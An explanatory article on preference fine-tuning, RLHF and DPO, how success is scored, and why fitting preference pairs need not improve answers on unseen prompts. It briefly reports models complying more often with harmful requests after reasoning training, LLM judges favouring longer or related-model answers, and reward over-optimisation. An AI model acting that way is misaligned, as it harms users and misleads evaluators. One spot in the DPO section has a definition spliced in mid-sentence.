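# Why language models that fit their preference data can still do worse on unseen prompts

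## Preference fine-tuning and the ways its success is scored

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model to favour the kind marked better. The method has been standard in building chat assistants since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. However, a model can get good at telling the better answer from the worse one, even on pairs kept out of training, and still write worse answers to requests unlike those in the pairs, a failure that the training numbers don't show.

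To understand how a language model can fit its preference data and still do worse on unseen prompts, we need to know what preference fine-tuning changes in the model and what each of the usual scores measures.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by drawing one token after another. Training on web text makes it good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by continuing the same next-token training on prompts (the requests) paired with good responses,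 scoring only the model's predictions of the response tokens. After SFT, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

SFT shows the model what a good response looks like, but not what makes one response better than another. Preference pairs add that comparison. Each consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the SFT model usually writes both responses and a person picks the one they prefer.

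Preference labels no longer come only from people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models, with all training data published, that were trained with SFT, then on preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the pairs were made. In 125,000 of them, the label depends only on which model wrote the response. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred one, and Qwen3-0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, wrote the rejected one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from those written by a pool of 23 open models. So "preferred" may mean that a person chose the response, that a model chose it, or only that a larger model wrote it.

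Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert credits it mainly with improving style and subtle qualities that are hard to specify, and with a smaller gain in capability, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks contributes more to performance in mathematics and code. Training recipes still differ considerably between developers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons one needs a link between "this response won" and some number that measures quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that one response beats another to

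P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73% and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them. The comparisons therefore do not determine how rewards on one prompt relate to rewards on another.

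The formula makes a fairly strong assumption about people, which real judges need not satisfy. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the formula requires A to beat C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5).

Developers fit the rewards with an explicit reward model. This is a language model with an added output that gives each response a single score. Training adjusts it to minimise the average over the pairs of

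−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

which is small when the preferred response gets a clearly higher score.

### RLHF and its ideal solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the person. The model under training, which the literature calls the policy, writes responses to prompts; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses with higher scores. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is to

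maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) ),

where E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses that the policy itself writes. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (Training that pushes too far against an imperfect reward model goes by the name of over-optimisation.)

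This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, some rearranging turns it into

−β · KL( π ‖ π⋆ ) + β · log Z(x),

where

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π⋆. In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by the exponential of reward over β, and rescale.

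Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and B's reward is higher by 1, so a judge picks B over A 73% of the time. With β = 1, the ideal policy writes B about 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it writes B about 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1 almost always. At β = 1, the penalty therefore makes the ideal policy write the worse answer more often than the better one, even when the optimisation works correctly.

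### DPO and the implicit reward

In practice nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every text the model could write. RLHF gets round this by trial and error: it samples, scores and updates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem with algebra. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π⋆(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

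The awkward last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can report. DPO puts the policy under training in the place of π⋆ and minimises the average over the pairs of

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model π on pairs of responses to a prompt x, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. For each pair, it minimizes the loss −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ), where π₀ is a fixed reference model, σ is the logistic function, and β is a positive constant that scales the log-ratios. The loss falls as π raises the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻, compared with π₀.

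This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward, β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ), in place of the score. The implicit reward is positive if the response has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less probable. In the toy case at β = 1, B has an implicit reward of about 0.70 and A of about −0.30, which gives the expected difference of 1.

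In theory, RLHF and DPO aim at the same policy, assuming that Bradley–Terry holds, the data determine the preferences, and training finds the optimum. But the two methods train on different text. RLHF samples complete responses from the policy and scores each one, whereas DPO on a fixed dataset only adjusts the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, without sampling from the policy.

### Three scores

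Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward:

reward accuracy = share of pairs (x, y⁺, y⁻) with R(x, y⁺) > R(x, y⁻),

where R is either the explicit reward model's score or the implicit reward. Ranking accuracy drops the reference model from the comparison and looks at the policy's probabilities alone:

ranking accuracy = share of pairs (x, y⁺, y⁻) with π(y⁺ | x) ≥ π(y⁻ | x).

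Papers often call either measure "preference accuracy". In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more practical, because users get text sampled from π, never from the ratio of π to π₀. They do not recommend it as a measure of quality, though. One defect is that the probability of a long response is the product of many token probabilities, so it tends to be low however good the response is. Dividing by length removes that effect, but nobody knows how to sample from the distribution that the resulting score describes.

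Win rate asks how the policy's own answers fare against those of an opponent μ, which may be another model or a set of reference texts:

win rate = E over prompts x, responses y from π and responses y′ from μ, of P(y beats y′ | x).

Here P is the verdict of whoever does the judging. Both accuracies use fixed text that someone else chose in advance. Win rate uses what the policy writes. The toy case shows how far apart they can lie, even for a policy that solves the RLHF objective perfectly:

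| Score | Text it uses | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Ideal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy (implicit reward) | The fixed pair, B preferred to A | 100% | 100% |
| Ranking accuracy | The same fixed pair | 0% | 100% |
| Win rate against the reference model | Fresh responses from both models | 55% | 60% |

The win rates count two identical answers as half a win. The scores also disagree on real datasets, for reasons that go well beyond this arithmetic.

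Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate is the only evaluation that meets two conditions, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probability. First, when the prompt and both responses are fixed, a higher chance of being preferred must give a higher value. Second, each prompt and response must count in proportion to how often it occurs. The accuracies fail the second condition because a pair in the dataset counts fully even if the policy would almost never write either response. The proof seems right, but it leaves open which prompts, opponent and judge to use, and most of the practical trouble with win rates comes from those choices.

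### What a high accuracy leaves unproven

A developer who sees high accuracy on the training pairs and expects good answers for users makes three inferences, and any one of them can be wrong even when the other two are right.

The most familiar gap is between a model's performance on its training pairs and on held-out pairs of the same kind. A model with billions of parameters can memorise its data, and Lambert notes that to avoid this, developers commonly train a reward model on the data only once. They can easily check for a gap by setting aside some of the pairs and scoring the model on them after training.

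Held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot test whether a model does well on new kinds of prompt. A prompt shift is a change in the kind of prompt between training and testing, as when a model trained on pairs about cooking is asked about tax returns. The generalisation gap is performance on prompts like the training prompts minus performance on prompts unlike them. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of a prompt shift by training on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and testing on comparisons between summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same labellers had judged both sets, so a drop in accuracy could not come from a change of taste.

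Lin and colleagues separate this from a response shift, in which the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source or have a different style. For their test, they kept the prompts of the UltraFeedback dataset, had versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, and asked GPT-4 which were better. Preference training can itself cause a response shift, because the policy's responses drift away from those in the preference pairs as it trains.

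A policy that judges given responses accurately may not write good ones. Accuracy on fixed pairs measures only how well it compares two existing responses. To answer a user, the policy has to find a good response among all the texts it could produce, and its accuracy on the pairs may be little evidence of how it handles most of them.

Even win rates are hard to interpret when the prompts change. Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser with DPO on Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. On news articles, the figure was 36%. The 25-point drop may reflect stronger human-written summaries as well as worse generalisation, because the summaries changed along with the prompts. Comparing methods on the same news articles avoids this problem. DPO's win rate there was 36%, compared with 26% for a policy they had trained with RLHF.

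### Who decides which answer is better

Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard, though an expensive one that depends on who the raters are. Most published win rates instead come from a model that reads the prompt and both responses and picks one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The main biases they identified were toward the response shown first, longer responses, and possibly the judge's own writing. To test the bias toward length, they took answers with numbered lists and added a rephrased copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answers in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9%.

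The wording of the judge's instructions can change which model wins a comparison. In the study by Rafailov and colleagues, people preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to the RLHF policy's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the instructions asked which summary covered the important points better and was more concise. When they asked only about the important points, it chose them 47% of the time, which would have reversed the experiment's conclusion.

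AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic benchmark, shows how much length can affect scores. A GPT-4 judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its response. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model, which scores 50% by construction, with added instructions about length. Its win rate was 22.9% when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then recomputes the win rate with the length term set to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6% and brought the ranking of models closer to the one from human votes, raising the rank correlation from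 0.94 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model trained to obey length instructions whose corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length its developers asked for.

Newer judges have lost some of these biases. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve of them with human labels on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The bias for the first position had nearly disappeared in the stronger judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but was still large in small models. The bias for longer responses was more persistent. On average, the judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and people 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people hardly differed when the responses were of similar length, but when one was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 points more often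 than people did. Longer responses also differ in content, so this gap does not reflect length alone, and only one annotator labelled each pair before a review. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points. The strongest judges in the test date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

A bias matters less if it averages out. Showing the responses in both orders averages out position bias. Length bias is harder to remove because preference training often changes response length, so the bias changes along with what the experiment is trying to measure. Adding more judges does not help much either. The five best judges in the test by Mikhailov and colleagues agreed with each other more than with people, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge. A developer who uses one model to label the training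 pairs and a similar one to score the result may well be teaching the policy a bias and then counting it as progress.

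## Quality on unseen prompts and the influence of the training prompts

Until 2023, researchers had mostly tested RLHF models on prompts like those used in training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed comparison on unfamiliar prompts. They started from Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 7B and compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling. RLHF trained the SFT model further, with β = 0.05. Best-of-16 sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the unchanged SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Because best-of-16 uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, it helps separate the effects of the two.

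The summarisation models learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, and their reward model from about 64,000 human comparisons. The unfamiliar test was to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues tested existing models from the AlpacaFarm project on new instructions of the familiar kind, then on two other sets. AlpacaEval is a mild prompt shift, since its instructions come from several other public datasets. "Sequential Instructions" is a harder one, because each prompt contains several steps and the later steps often depend on the earlier ones. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference text, either a human-written summary or an answer from an older OpenAI model.

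RLHF beat SFT on every test set, whether or not it resembled the training data. Best-of-16 did best at summarising and came between the other two at following instructions. All three summarised news articles worse than Reddit posts, by about the same amount. Their generalisation gaps were also about equal on AlpacaEval. Sequential Instructions was the only test set where RLHF's performance dropped clearly less than SFT's.

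The reward model was nearly as accurate on news articles as on Reddit posts, picking the preferred summary in 71.6% of the news pairs and 75.8% of the Reddit pairs. Human labellers also agree with each other less about news summaries, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach, so the reward model may not have got worse. Kirk and colleagues use this to explain why best-of-16 and SFT had the same gap between Reddit and news. If the SFT model and the reward model had both got worse on news, the two losses should have added up, and best-of-16 should have fallen further than SFT. The drop probably came from the model that wrote the summaries, unless the human-written news summaries were harder to beat.

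### Why absolute quality and the gap give different verdicts

Models trained with RLHF gave better answers on unfamiliar prompts, but their generalisation gap was mostly no smaller. Both can be true because a model can be better on familiar and unfamiliar prompts alike and still lose as much quality as a worse model when the prompts change.

There is also a problem with measuring the gap in win-rate points. Take two policies, A and B, and suppose that A's answers are always better than B's by one unit of reward. On familiar prompts, A's answers are as good as the reference texts. On unfamiliar prompts, the reference texts are two units better than A's answers. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these win rates:

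| Comparison | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against the reference texts | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| B against the reference texts | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| A against B | 73% | 73% | 0 points |

A's advantage over B has not changed, but A appears to generalise much worse because B's win rate started low and had less room to fall. Comparing the two policies directly avoids this problem, as the last row shows.

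Kirk and colleagues ran such a comparison for the instruction-following models. RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, and best-of-16 gained about as much. They take this as a sign that both generalise better than SFT even where the gaps look equal. This is weak evidence, because a win rate near 25% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the familiar test set adds its own error. In the paper's discussion, they are more cautious and describe RLHF as generalising "similarly or slightly worse" than SFT on the milder shifts. In the slides for their conference talk, they omit this qualification and pair RLHF with strong generalisation and SFT with weak.

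For a developer choosing a model, quality on unseen prompts matters more than the gap, and RLHF did better on it throughout. Some of its lead may come from length, since Kirk and colleagues note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which can raise their scores from a GPT-4 judge. They also found that RLHF reduced output diversity.

### SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with new rules

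Later comparisons have moved to larger models and to tasks whose answers a program can check. The best known is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, who trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model combines four cards with arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the commands changed from compass directions to "left", "right" and the like. The prompt always stated the rule in force. Success under the new rules, in per cent, was as follows (for navigation, the share of single steps that were correct):

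| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The title became a slogan, but it doesn't fit the experiment neatly, because Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an SFT model, which they found necessary to get answers in a stable format. Three groups have since disputed the general claim, each identifying a different flaw in how earlier studies had used SFT.

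In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute poor generalization after supervised fine-tuning to training prompts that never change. They trained Qwen and Llama models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then tested the models on the same puzzles with prompts that renamed the commands to numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols. The Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones. When Lin, Sang and colleagues gave it prompts with the new names but scored its moves by the old ones, it solved 93%. So the model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. When they picked four random words as command names for each training example, success with the unseen names rose to between 84% and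 92%. A version trained with reinforcement learning reached between 55% and 76%.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, attribute poor results on unfamiliar tasks to too little training. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics and little or not at all elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, scores on several unfamiliar tasks fell at first and then rose above their starting point, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate made the model worse at nearly everything, including mathematics.

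Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning and SFT usually get different amounts of data. Their reinforcement learning sampled eight answers to each mathematics problem, while SFT used one. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and ordinary SFT fell short. SFT came close when they gave it as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It matched reinforcement learning when they added the roughly 98,000 wrong answers, and outperformed it when a tenth of the answers came from a stronger model.

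These averages may partly reflect formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model trained with SFT on the stronger model's answers scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it failed to state its choice in the expected form. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the same test from 9.2% to 45.7%, which accounts for about 3 of the 10 points it added to the average.

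The slogan is too strong, but the replies do not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary. The best SFT data in the study by Hou and colleagues came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and so did the reasoning that Lin, Sang and colleagues used in their strongest SFT results. Lin, Sang and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, which inflates the scores of every method they compared. The replies do show that the result of a comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning can depend on the data rather than the objective. The same doubt applies to the comparison by Kirk and colleagues, whose SFT summariser saw one reference summary per post, whereas their RLHF policy learned from its own samples and, through the reward model, from 64,000 human comparisons.

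### How a preference spreads from one prompt to another

Why should a preference learned on one prompt affect another at all? Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, work out an answer for a simplified version of DPO. Each response is a single token. The model turns a prompt x into a vector g(x), called its embedding, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every possible token. Training changes only W, which starts at W₀. Let y⁺ now stand for a vector with a 1 in the position of the preferred token and zeros elsewhere, and y⁻ for the same with the rejected token. The margin m, meaning the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, is then

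m = β · (y⁺ − y⁻)ᵀ (W − W₀) g(x).

A training step on pair i adds a multiple of (y⁺ᵢ − y⁻ᵢ) g(xᵢ)ᵀ to W. Putting this into the formula for the margin of some other prompt j shows that this margin changes at a rate proportional to

β² · average over training pairs i of σ(−mᵢ) · [(y⁺ᵢ − y⁻ᵢ) · (y⁺ⱼ − y⁻ⱼ)] · [g(xᵢ) · g(xⱼ)].

The factor σ(−mᵢ) is large while the model still ranks pair i wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, so these pairs have the most influence. The first bracket is 2 if both prompts have the same preferred and rejected tokens, −2 if the two tokens are swapped, and 0 if the prompts share no preferred or rejected tokens. The second bracket measures how similar the two embeddings are.

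Suppose training teaches a model to answer "yes" rather than "no" to certain statements. The model will also become more likely to answer "yes" to a new statement with a similar embedding, whether or not "yes" is correct. Training will not affect its answer to a statement whose embedding is at right angles to those of all the training prompts. In this simplified setting, a preference carries over to a new prompt only to the extent that the model already represents that prompt as similar to the training prompts.

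Im and Li also prove a guarantee, for which they have to assume a good deal about the data. There are K concepts, such as honesty or compassion, and each has one tight cluster of prompts that fit the concept and another of prompts that don't. The directions that separate these clusters are at right angles for different concepts. Every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred and rejected response. In the 2024 version of the paper, with Q training prompts from each cluster and some further conditions, DPO soon ranks every training pair correctly. With high probability, the share of new pairs that it ranks wrongly is then at most

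2 · K · Q² · exp( −Q^(1/4) / 6 ).

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. With a single concept, this bound stays above 1 until Q reaches about 5.6 billion. It is a simplified form of a tighter bound in the appendix. Even a tight bound of this kind would leave the main question open, because it applies to held-out pairs with prompts from the same clusters, not to a prompt shift, and it limits errors in ranking responses, not in writing them. Im and Li give no guarantee for responses longer than one token, although the same similarities between embeddings appear in their equation for that case.

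Their experiments used statements that do or do not fit a given persona. They trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at a time. With more personas, the margins grew more slowly on both training statements and new ones, as the theory predicts. Because this result is about speed, it doesn't show whether a model trained for long enough on 16 personas generalises worse than one trained on a single persona. The 16-persona model may well generalise better.

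### Wrong labels

Real preference labels contain mistakes. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in one popular dataset are wrong. They extend their theory to N training prompts that fall into two clusters with opposite preferences. A number γ describes how tightly each cluster concentrates around its centre, and chance flips each label with probability ε. If the clusters lie far enough apart and

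ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √( log N / N )

for some constant C, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp( −d · γ² / (5 · (2 + γ)) ),

where d is the length of the embedding vectors and c is another constant. The limit on the error does not contain ε. As long as there is enough data for the amount of noise, the correct labels outvote the wrong ones within each cluster. The amount of data needed grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², so 25% wrong labels call for four times as much as clean labels do, and 40% for twenty-five times as much.

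This depends on the mistakes being random. A judge who favours long answers makes mistakes that are mostly in the same direction, so more data from the same judge will not cancel them out.

Im and Li tested the prediction on Llama 3.1 8B by flipping a growing share of labels. They used statements about two behaviours, and the model's embeddings separated one behaviour more clearly than the other. Accuracy on the better separated behaviour held up until the noise was high, while accuracy on the other soon began to fall. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both behaviours more clearly and withstood more noise, while a smaller model separated them less clearly and withstood less. So the effect of bad labels depends on the model as well as the dataset. The test statements came from the same datasets as the training statements, so this experiment also didn't test prompt shift.

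### More prompts and more varied prompts

If a new prompt benefits from training prompts that resemble it, it makes sense to spread the training prompts widely. The Sokoban experiment supports this, but variety helped with little beyond the features that varied in training. Training with random command names let the Qwen model cope with new names, but its success fell from 64% to 53% on a larger grid, and from 19% to 9% on a larger grid with two boxes. Lin, Sang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the card game from the study by Chu and colleagues. They trained on several values for the face cards, all 10 or lower. Success rose from 23% to 71% when the face cards counted as 5 in the test, but only from 7% to 9% when they counted as 12.

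Having more prompts helps less if the model sees each of them only once. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 problems with a single pass through 20,000, keeping the number and size of training steps the same. The smaller set gave better results on most tests, including 59.9% against 46.8% on the science questions. Eight passes through all 20,000 problems raised that score to 63.3% but took eight times as much computation, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra variety.

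Variety in the responses seems to help too. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the solution methods in their training answers and found 138, most of them rare. Sampling more answers to each problem added more of the rare methods. As the dataset grew, models used these methods more often on tasks outside mathematics and solved more questions with them. This is a correlation, but it would explain why training on several answers to the same problem can help with other kinds of problems.

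All of this evidence comes from SFT on tasks with checkable answers. Preference pairs instead teach a contrast between two responses, and a wider set of prompts could introduce conflicting preferences. If two prompts have similar embeddings but opposite preferences, Im and Li's equation implies that training on each one moves the model in the wrong direction on the other.

### Training against the worst plausible shift

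Nobody can collect every kind of prompt in advance, so distributionally robust training is meant to make up for the missing data by changing the objective. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the training pairs. The robust version minimises the largest loss that could result from altering the data within a set limit. The size of the limit determines which shifts in the data count as plausible.

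*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies this at three levels, each with its own limit. At the group level, the adversary can give more weight to the groups of training pairs on which the model does worst. At the prompt level, it slightly shifts each prompt's embedding in a direction that raises the loss, without changing the two responses. At the preference level, it can flip up to a share ρ of the labels.

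The preference level leads to a simple formula. If the adversary flips a share q of the labels on a pair with margin m, the expected loss is

(1 − q) · (−log σ(m)) + q · (−log σ(−m)) = −log σ(m) + q · m.

Flipping raises the loss only when m is positive, and then the adversary uses its whole allowance. The robust loss is therefore

−log σ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0).

The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m between the two responses grows. The robust loss reaches its minimum at m = log( (1 − ρ) / ρ ) for any ρ between 0 and 1/2, which is about 4.6 when ρ is 1% and 2.9 when it is 5%. Widening the margin beyond that point does not lower the robust loss any further.

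Jian and Yang tested preference accuracy on short texts that express emotions, using preferences generated by reward functions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. WDPO is an earlier robust method that puts a single limit on changes to the data as a whole.

| Test pairs | DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training pairs | 86.87 | 84.87 | 86.95 |
| Different mix of groups | 81.80 | 82.72 | 84.61 |
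| Synonyms in the prompts | 83.17 | 85.08 | 85.47 |
| Different preferences | 82.93 | 84.01 | 85.44 |
| All three shifts together | 82.60 | 84.21 | 85.25 |

TPO matches DPO's accuracy on familiar pairs and loses less accuracy under every shift. WDPO has no generalisation gap on the prompts with synonyms, but its accuracy on familiar pairs is two points lower than DPO's, so judging it by the gap alone would overstate its merit. With Llama 3.2 1B, there was less room for improvement because synonyms lowered plain DPO's accuracy by less than one point.

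Replacing words with synonyms changes a prompt far less than moving from Reddit posts to news does. A small change to an embedding may be a fair model of rewording, but there is no reason to think it resembles a change of subject. TPO also keeps the response pairs fixed, so it doesn't directly protect against a shift in the responses.

Jian and Yang also ran six standard benchmarks on the trained Llama models, which had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. TPO's clearest gain over DPO was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4 with DPO and between 77.5 and 79.6 with TPO, depending on ρ. TPO scored 77.6 with ρ set to zero, so its label-flipping part accounts for only some of the gain. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other at every model size.

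Theoretical guarantees for these methods indicate how much data they need. In Jian and Yang's guarantee, the distance between the learned and ideal parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the size of the smallest group, so halving that distance can take sixteen times as much data. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prove a faster rate for a related family of robust methods, at which four times as much data is enough to halve the distance, and show that it holds for WDPO too. Both proofs use a simplified policy and assume that the data already cover every direction in which responses can differ, which is a strong assumption when the concern is a kind of prompt missing from the data.

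### Training on reasons as well as answers

Another approach is to teach the model to write responses that include the reasoning behind an answer, because that reasoning might apply to prompts where the answer itself would be wrong.

In the experiments by Lin, Sang and colleagues, written-out reasoning helped where varied prompts had not. In the card game, the Qwen model trained on answers alone, under a single rule, solved 7% of problems when the face cards counted as 12. When reasoning was added to the training data, still under a single rule, it solved 85%. On the hardest Sokoban puzzles, success rose from 19% to 28% with reasoning and to 40% with both reasoning and varied command names, compared with 10% for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

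Ren and colleagues made a more direct comparison by deleting the long reasoning from their mathematics data, leaving a short worked solution and the answer. When trained with the reasoning, Qwen3-14B-Base did better on programming (55.1% against 40.3%) and on the science questions (63.3% against 48.3%). When trained without it, the model did better on IFEval (71.7% against 68.9%), and its answers to open-ended requests got higher scores from a reward model. These last two results held for all three main models tested. Smaller models gained little from the reasoning and tended to copy its length without its usefulness.

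Neither study gives direct evidence about reasons for preferring one answer to another, or about written principles that a developer wants a model to follow. The reasoning in both works out a checkable answer, and neither used preference pairs. Ren and colleagues did look at safety, where the habits carried over from mathematics did harm. After training on the long reasoning, models complied with harmful requests more often, and their reasoning included justifications such as "for educational purposes". Training on the same data without the long reasoning reduced safety much less.

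## Why ranking pairs correctly does not guarantee better answers

A preference-trained model can rank most of its training pairs correctly and still write poor answers, even to the prompts in those pairs.

Suppose a reference model gives the preferred answer to some prompt a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −40. Numbers of this size are normal even for short answers, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. DPO with β = 0.1 then lowers the two log-probabilities to −62 and −50.

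| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −60 | −40 | −20 |
| Log-probability after training | −62 | −50 | −12 |
| Implicit reward | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The loss on this pair starts at −log σ(0) = 0.693 and falls to −log σ(0.8) = 0.371. Reward accuracy counts the pair as correct, because the rejected answer has lost more probability than the preferred one. But the policy is still e¹², or about 160,000, times more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. (The preferred answer has also become less likely, a common side effect of DPO.)

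### How low the loss has to fall

Chen and colleagues worked out when DPO corrects a ranking like this one. Let c measure how strongly the reference model favours the rejected answer:

c = log( π₀(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ),

which is 20 in the example. The margin m between the two implicit rewards is then

m = β · log( π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) ) + β · c.

The policy ranks the pair correctly when the first term is at least zero, so m has to reach βc. Since the loss is −log σ(m), which falls as m grows, this is the same as requiring

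loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

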